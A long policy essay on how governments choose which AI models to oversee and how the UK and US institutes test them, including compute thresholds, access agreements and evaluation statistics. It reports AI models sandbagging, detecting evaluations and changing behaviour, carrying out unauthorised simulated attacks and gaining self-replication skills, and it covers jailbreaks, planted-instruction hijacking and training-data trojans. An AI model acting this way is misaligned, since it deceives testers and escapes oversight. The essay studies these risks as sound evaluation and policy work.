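Two trends make a fixed compute threshold less accurate every year. The training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers ordinary products too. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so dangerous abilities can appear in models further and further below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary products, but it would also leave more models with dangerous abilities below it.

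Which problem matters more depends on what the government wants to find. If it wants early notice of abilities that no model has had before, it should follow the largest training runs, and a compute threshold that rises over time will do that fairly well. If it wants to know about every model that could help a novice make a pathogen, the threshold would have to fall over time. The government would eventually have to watch hundreds of small developers and would lose the simplicity that made compute an attractive measure. I think much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from confusing these two aims.

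Capable models below the EU line already exist. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. It has 32 billion parameters, so by the formula above it would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the line too.

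Distillation is one way to build such a model. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, then 10^24 to train a small model on the parent's answers. Under the Commission's counting rules, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate those answers but not the 10^26 used to train the parent. The usual reply is that the regulator already knows about the developer because the parent is above the threshold. This works if the developer sells the parent in the EU, but less well if it keeps the parent in-house or if another company builds the small model.

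Developers can also spend more compute after training, by letting a model reason longer before it answers or by having it try many times and choosing the best attempt. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU and US thresholds don't count this compute. In his illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that does more work per question. Defenders of thresholds can fairly answer that many reasoning models are built on large models that exceed the thresholds anyway, as Epoch AI believes of OpenAI's o1 and o3, though the mini models are exceptions.

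Regulating compute at run time would be much more intrusive, since a regulator would monitor people's individual requests instead of a few training runs. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of doing it and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

Compute thresholds can also miss narrow models. A model that designs proteins or viruses might be dangerous with a small fraction of a chatbot's compute, so Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. No other rule in the table has a separate threshold for biology. Under the Commission's guideline, a model that produces only biological sequences would normally not count as general-purpose, for the same reason that a weather model does not.

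Governments mostly rely on developers to report how much compute they used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no regime had an independent technical way to check reported compute or to find undisclosed training runs. Cloud companies could in principle confirm how many chips a customer used, but some developers own their data centres. Bommasani and colleagues warn in the California report that self-assessment can fail badly, and cite an earlier New York policy on AI that let companies decide whether its rules applied to them.

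Few people on either side now defend compute as a complete test. In Ansari's account, the critic Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, while researchers more sympathetic to using compute still want capability tests and monitoring after release. The California report recommends using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers who may deserve a closer look. That seems right, provided something else can catch the models the filter misses.

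### Other ways to choose

| Trigger | Example | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $100 million in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Before training | Hard to compare between developers |
| Capability tests | Classified cyber threshold in US Executive Order 14409 | After training | Depends on the quality of the tests |
| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users in the EU AI Act | After release | Misses harms that need only one user |
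| Developer's revenue | $500 million in SB 53 | At any time | Misses small developers |
| Designation by an official | European Commission's power under the AI Act | Once the official knows of the model | Depends on information and judgement |

A limit on training cost works much like a limit on compute, except that it allows more FLOP as chips become cheaper. The two can also give quite different results. Dario Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would put it below SB 1047's $100 million limit, but Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was 3.6 times the EU's compute limit.

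Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about. A regulator worried about cyberattacks can test whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, regardless of how the model gained that ability. Other people can also repeat the test, which is seldom possible with a compute estimate. But the developer learns the result only after training the model, and a poor test may miss an ability. The AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks to its criteria. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six reports on how to regulate general-purpose models, covering compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

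Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or biased hiring. The EU already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the bloc. Counting users makes little sense for weapons risks, because one competent terrorist among a hundred users is enough to make a model dangerous.

Revenue is easy to check, but regulators can learn little about a model from it. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build very influential models, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53, which became law three months after their report, avoids part of this problem by applying the compute test first. A small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has the basic duties, and its revenue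 affects only whether it has additional duties.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider the model's size, training data, test results and users, and the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. This flexibility makes the outcome harder for developers to predict, and the Commission has to learn about a model before it can designate it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

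## The new government testing bodies and how they get access

Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to watch, but the threshold is a poor guide to what a developer's model can do. Finding that out requires testing the model, preferably before its release, so a private company has to give testers access to an unreleased product. Britain and the United States both announced institutes for this work in November 2023, but neither institute has a legal right to the models it tests.

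### What a testing body needs

The testing bodies' scarcest resource is skilled staff. Getting a model to perform at its full ability takes much the same skills as building one, and AI companies pay more for those skills than governments do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute, AISI, with bringing top technical talent into government anyway.

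An institute can usually test a model without much computing power of its own, because the model runs on its developer's machines and the institute only sends it questions. It needs more if it runs an open-weight model itself. At two bytes each, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, so a tester would need at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model.

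What a tester can learn depends on the kind of access it has. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about making nerve agents. Through the public interface that paying customers use, the model might refuse them all. That is evidence that the safeguards work against direct requests, but it doesn't show how many questions the model could answer without them. If the developer then supplies a version that doesn't refuse, and it answers 70 questions correctly, the tester learns what an attacker would gain by getting round the safeguards.

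A tester who has the model's parameters can also fine-tune the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, study its internal activity, and ask secret questions on a government computer where the developer cannot record them. Companies that sell closed models guard their parameters, so governments have this kind of access mostly to open-weight models.

Someone also has to act on the test results. If an institute tells only the developer about a weakness, the company can fix it before attackers hear of it, but outsiders can't check that it did. Publishing the result lets outsiders check, but may also help attackers. Telling only ministers and security agencies helps them plan, but gives no information to customers who are deciding whether to trust the model.

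### AISI

The AI Security Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, describes itself as a directorate of the UK's science department, which means ministers can rename or redirect it without a vote in Parliament. Its original jobs were to test advanced models, research AI safety and share what it learned. It is not a regulator, so it cannot block a release, and it does not certify models as safe.

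By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to *Our 2025 year in review*, by its then director (Beaumont, 2025). Its red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses in their biological safeguards, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's refusals on almost any subject. AISI also built a test for early signs that a model can copy itself, and tested ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability from the tester. With Anthropic, it studied how a small amount of corrupted training data can plant a trojan, the kind of hidden behaviour that the TrojAI contests were about.

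This work depends on agreements with developers. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications. The British government also has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and Beaumont notes that each includes a commitment to work with AISI. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI also cover using the companies' models in public services, so the government is negotiating with both companies as a possible customer as well as a tester.

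AISI gives developers the details of the weaknesses it finds, and in December 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* for the public, based on two years of tests. Other testers can use its free software, Inspect, which several national institutes have adopted. The institute's two directors can also write directly to the prime minister, and on 30 November 2026 AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Parliament has found AISI harder to reach. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July.

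### CAISI

The American institute opened inside NIST. Developers had also submitted software to NIST's face recognition tests voluntarily, but they had a good commercial reason, because a high ranking helped them win customers. A government report on how well a chatbot explains pathogens is much less useful for sales.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also work closely with the UK's AISI to suggest safety improvements. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their results.

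In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mission, but it remained part of NIST and kept its testing role. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the administration's priorities. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. One stated purpose of the agreements is to understand "the state of international AI competition", and the announcement contains no promise to work with AISI. The administration did not disclose the detailed terms.

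By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. This number is not comparable with AISI's 30, because AISI counted models rather than evaluations, and a tester can evaluate one model several times.

CAISI also convenes a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They bring knowledge that NIST lacks. For example, grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons requires someone who knows the correct answers, many of which are classified. The taskforce dates from November 2024, under President Biden. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents it as part of a sharp reversal by the Trump administration in May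 2026, which understates the continuity between the two administrations.

The centre's most obvious weakness is its small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, but withdrew that proposal too.

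The centre is small and has to draw on outside expertise. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with the centre. A Scale executive told FedScoop that government officials chose the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. This division of labour seems sensible apart from a possible conflict of interest, since Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

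CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, ABC News reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics shape the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

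### What the new names changed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also said a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

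The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, criticised the change in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It pointed to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and saw the change as a sign that the government was turning toward using frontier AI in defence, where the models' own vulnerabilities could endanger national security. On this view, an institute that exists to find faults in the models might end up helping the armed forces adopt them.

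AISI's supporters think the new remit gives it more focus, and Beaumont describes the remit as clearer. A reasonable case for it is that few organisations outside government can test a model on weapons knowledge, while universities and charities can study bias in any model that is on sale. However, they cannot study a model before its release, and nobody took over testing for bias at that stage.

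The British renaming changed less than either side suggests. Bias had never been prominent in AISI's testing. The first results it published, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. Loss of control, the possibility that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, stayed in the remit. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The work on self-replication and sandbagging continued. Some work related to misinformation did too, and ten months after the renaming AISI published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants in the journal *Science*.

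The American change was more political. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. His list did not include discrimination, misinformation or loss of control of AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

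In the same plan, the administration brought back testing for one form of bias by asking CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. This is legitimate to measure, but a government can test both how a model treats Taiwan and how it treats women applying for jobs. The administration's choice between them reflects its politics more than the science of testing.

The centre's everyday work seems to have survived all this fairly well. Scale's agreement dates from February 2025, before the renaming, and led to its first test 20 months later. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that an order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The House bill, written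 before the order, would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre's budget and ability to publish probably matter more than its name, and the administration has reportedly stopped it from releasing reports on models' capabilities.

### Other countries and the international network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Many mainly do research and write guidance, and few have AISI's access to unreleased models.

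| Body | Mandate | Power to obtain a model | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Test frontier models and research serious risks | None; relies on agreements | About $80 million a year, judging by the American comparison |
| US CAISI | Test for national security risks; main government contact for AI developers | None; relies on agreements | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Can demand information and access, and fine developers that refuse | Part of the European Commission's budget |
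| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Research and testing methods, based at a university | None | S$50 million for its host centre, announced in 2022 |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Test models and advise regulators | None | A$29.9 million to set it up |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of these five. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer complies with the law or if the Office suspects a systemic risk. It can require the developer to provide access through an interface or the source code. But these powers are tied to duties that mainly apply to models on the European market, so they may be less useful for testing unreleased models.

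Japan set up its institute within a government agency for information technology in February 2024, and the institute has concentrated on guides to evaluation and red-teaming. South Korea opened one within a public electronics research institute in November 2024. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the new body a legal basis. Germany is still setting one up.

China has two separate arrangements. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links existing universities and laboratories and represents Chinese AI safety research abroad, much as an AI safety institute would. The country's internet regulator handles compulsory checks. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering chatbots to the Chinese public, and much of the assessment concerns political content. A government can therefore have the power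 to inspect every model before release but use it mostly for purposes that have little to do with the dangers AISI looks for.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of institutes. It first met in San Francisco that November. Countries could join without a working institute. Australia was a member from the start but only announced its own institute a year later.

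The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, which used Llama 3.1 405B. An open-weight model suited the test because each country could run its own copy without negotiating with Meta. The test covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when summarising a text. Two more exercises followed in 2025, one on testing models in different languages and the other on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying things. The members wanted to learn whether institutes that follow the same plan get the same results, which matters if one country is to rely on another's tests.

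In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presents the new name as a commitment to rigorous evidence. The name also leaves out "safety", a word the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. Leaving it out probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved. Measurement is a narrower basis for cooperation than safety, because countries can agree on a model's score without agreeing on whether it is too high.

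### Voluntary access and its price

Voluntary agreements were quicker to make than laws. The American institute signed its first agreements less than a year after the White House announced the institute, while the EU took more than five years to go from the first draft of the AI Act to enforceable powers over general-purpose models. In 2023, nobody could have written a good law on testing frontier models, because the tests barely existed.

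The other advantage is trust. A company that wants help will lend its engineers, explain how its safeguards work and provide a version of the model without them, while a company obeying an order may supply only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer the questions. Beaumont says that developers keep working with AISI because its tests are rigorous and realistic. A hostile inspection probably would not have produced the joint study of corrupted training data.

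The article in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* opposes all compulsory government tests. It argues that the market would produce better tests, that waiting for approval would put American developers behind foreign competitors, and that large companies might use the rules to keep out open-source rivals. The worry about delay is fair, but the market argument is weaker for weapons risks, because most of the people a pathogen would harm are not the developer's customers and cannot demand a test.

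The disadvantage is that a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and its home government can pressure it to do so. This happened to AISI in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to hold back new models until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and access returned only after Britain's AI minister lobbied for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A model can go from final testing to release in less time than that.

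A British law would have helped only partly. Parliament could have made testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, and developers would have had to weigh the British market against the wishes of their own government. Most would probably have delayed the British release. That would have kept the British public from using an untested product, but AISI would still have had no access to the model while it was in use elsewhere.

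Without any access agreements, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still have studied open-weight models. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI could have used such models to learn roughly what the frontier models of half a year earlier could do, at least in hacking, but it could not have warned ministers about a new ability before criminals had a chance to use it.

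Dependence may also affect what a tester is willing to say. An institute that embarrasses a company risks losing access to that company's next model, and the companies help to pay for some related work. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI has also urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding to please a developer. But most findings about unreleased models are private, so outsiders would probably not know if one had.

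Pressure is growing in Britain to make access a legal duty. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a UK Parliament committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments are still enough. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie calls on ministers to keep Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. A modest law could guarantee AISI a version of each such model with reduced safeguards for a fixed period before any British release, and leave the joint research voluntary. Companies would still have reasons to cooperate on that research, which would preserve most of their trust in AISI, and a developer could not avoid tests just before releasing its most dangerous model.

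*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's parameters and training records does not fix this. A face recognition algorithm gives the same similarity score whether or not NIST is testing it. But an institute testing a frontier model could have a legal right to full access, the right version, enough time and the developer's full cooperation, and still measure how the model behaves in a test rather than how it will behave in use.

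## How governments test a general-purpose model

NIST could test a face matcher by counting its errors on labelled photographs, because the software did only one task. AISI and CAISI instead pick a harm that worries the government, work out which abilities someone would need to cause it, and test the model for those abilities. A result such as "the best models complete half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks" depends on a series of choices, many of which another tester could reasonably have made differently.

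### From a threat to a number

If ministers fear that people with little training will use a model to break into company networks, the tester first writes down who the attackers are, what they want and what stops them today. A technically skilled model would help attackers a lot if they lack that skill, but much less if they already have it and cannot launder the money they make. In the second case, the tester should test the model for a different ability.

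The tester then splits the attack into the skills it requires, such as finding a weakness in a program, and writes tasks for each one. Many cyber tasks are "capture-the-flag" exercises. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to break in to read it. Grading is easy because the model either returns the right text or doesn't.

A score also needs a yardstick, so human specialists take the same test. Their score, or the time they need, becomes the expert baseline.

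The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its full ability. A language model only produces text, so to attack a computer it needs extra software, called a scaffold, that runs its commands and sends back the results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that two weeks of work on the scaffold for one leading model raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A tester with only a few days to work on the scaffold before a release would have underestimated the same model.

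Models don't respond the same way every time, so AISI normally runs each task ten times. That gives only a rough idea of how well a model does on any single task. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the standard error (a measure of how far the result is likely to be from the true success rate) is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For five successes in ten runs, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 16 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the true rate could be between about 19% and 81%. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That difference could easily be due to chance.

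An average over many tasks is more reliable. AISI calculates its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Running every task a thousand times would barely reduce it, because most of the spread comes from some tasks being harder than others.

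NIST's 2026 guidance on this problem separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, Executive Gov reports. Governments usually want to know the general accuracy, and only adding questions improves that estimate, while more runs of the same questions give a better estimate for the fixed set. AISI's formula also treats every task as independent, but twenty tasks that depend on the same trick provide less evidence than twenty different ones. AISI has released a statistical method called HiBayES that accounts for such groupings.

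### AISI's tests, from exam questions to experiments with people

The simplest tests are question sets. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology, on tasks such as designing an experiment or interpreting the output of a scientific program. Its experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025 the best models scored up to about 61% in biology, which is 60% higher than the experts' score in relative terms.

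Some of the questions cover troubleshooting, the help a person needs when an experiment goes wrong. On the biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the most advanced models scored roughly 83%, which is almost 90% higher in relative terms. This comparison is slightly weaker than it sounds because some of the experts may have spent little time in a laboratory. Most had PhDs in a relevant subject, but AISI also accepted equivalent professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy.

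In a long-form task, the model has to write a complete protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders score the protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks something essential. AISI had people try some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were accurate. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. They can write one in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours.

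In agent tasks, testers give the model tools and let it act. In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone early in a security career. By late 2025, the best models completed 50% on average. That year AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, success rates rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

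AISI divides self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, into stages such as obtaining money and computing power. On 11 tasks that test these stages, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The tasks are simplified, and to replicate in practice a model would have to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Models also did worse at the later stages.

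Testers use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether a model can link the steps of an attack. In one range, AISI hid nine flags that together made up a multi-step attack. The models it tested in 2025 could increasingly find the easiest of the first three flags, but could seldom find the other two. By May 2026, a model had completed both of AISI's ranges from start to finish, including a 32-step simulated attack on a company.

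Simulations can also test a model's tendencies. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A question set couldn't have shown this, because a model able to attack a supplier's software won't necessarily do so.

AISI used expert red-teaming to compare two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. A novice would probably need far longer.

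This is good evidence that a developer can make attacks much harder, but it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. Simple, widely known attacks worked on some recent models, and the same model's safeguards were often much easier to get past on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't automatically better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The developer's effort on defences seemed to matter more.

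Uplift studies measure whether a model actually helps people. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Some could use frontier models, while others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% succeed without the model, the calculation is:

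- Odds without the model: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25
- Odds with the model: 0.25 × 4.7 = 1.175
- Share who succeed with the model: 1.175 ÷ (1 + 1.175) = 54%

The ends of the confidence interval would give 41% and 66%. Readers need the starting rate to interpret the odds ratio, because if only 2% succeeded without the model, the same ratio would raise the figure to about 9%.

Writing a feasible protocol is also easier than carrying it out, and only a laboratory trial can test whether people can carry it out. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence because the keenest participants may have both used the model more and worked more carefully.

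As more people use AI every day, a control group without any model becomes less realistic. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the nonprofit model evaluator METR, describes a pilot that instead randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This design measures how much the newer model improves on the older one, but not how much either helps compared with working unaided. Official guidance on uplift studies is still at an early stage, and NIST opened the first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November.

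AISI also runs experiments on harms to ordinary users. In two randomised trials, it compared people who used a chatbot to research political questions with people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more accurate information and less misinformation, to almost the same extent. AISI notes that other studies have reached different conclusions.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

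To compare models released years apart, AISI estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resembled the tasks in the test.

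In its December 2025 report, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Part of the change may come from the choice of period, because the new estimate starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted.

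The estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out each of the models before Mythos Preview in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups' results are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months since 2024 from Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals. This agreement is more reassuring about the direction of change than about the method, because Lyptus and AISI both took their method from METR.

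The human times are a weak point. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those. Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model, because models and people may find different tasks hard.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

AISI's trends report doesn't name the models it tested, but CAISI's best-known publications compare named Chinese models with American ones, as the White House's AI Action Plan instructed. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025. It compared three open-weight DeepSeek models with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

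The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round refusals, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

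Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. Hartford is right that CAISI's results don't show that DeepSeek planted anything. They do show that outsiders can hijack a DeepSeek agent more easily, which should worry a company that gives one access to its email. The announcement also gives some results only as ratios. An increase from 1% to 12% and one from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold, but they would call for very different precautions.

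The comparison of refusals matters mainly for people who use a model through a hosted service. In a later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, NIST noted that its tests cover only prompt-based attacks and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. GLM-5.2 may also be harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, so DeepSeek's results may not apply to models from its Chinese competitors.

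The second DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, followed in May 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
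| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% | 63% | No result |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

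chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts ability into points, and every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 points and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

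On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek's own paper estimated the lag at three to six months, but says it felt longer. AISI estimated four to seven months from its cyber tests (see the previous section).

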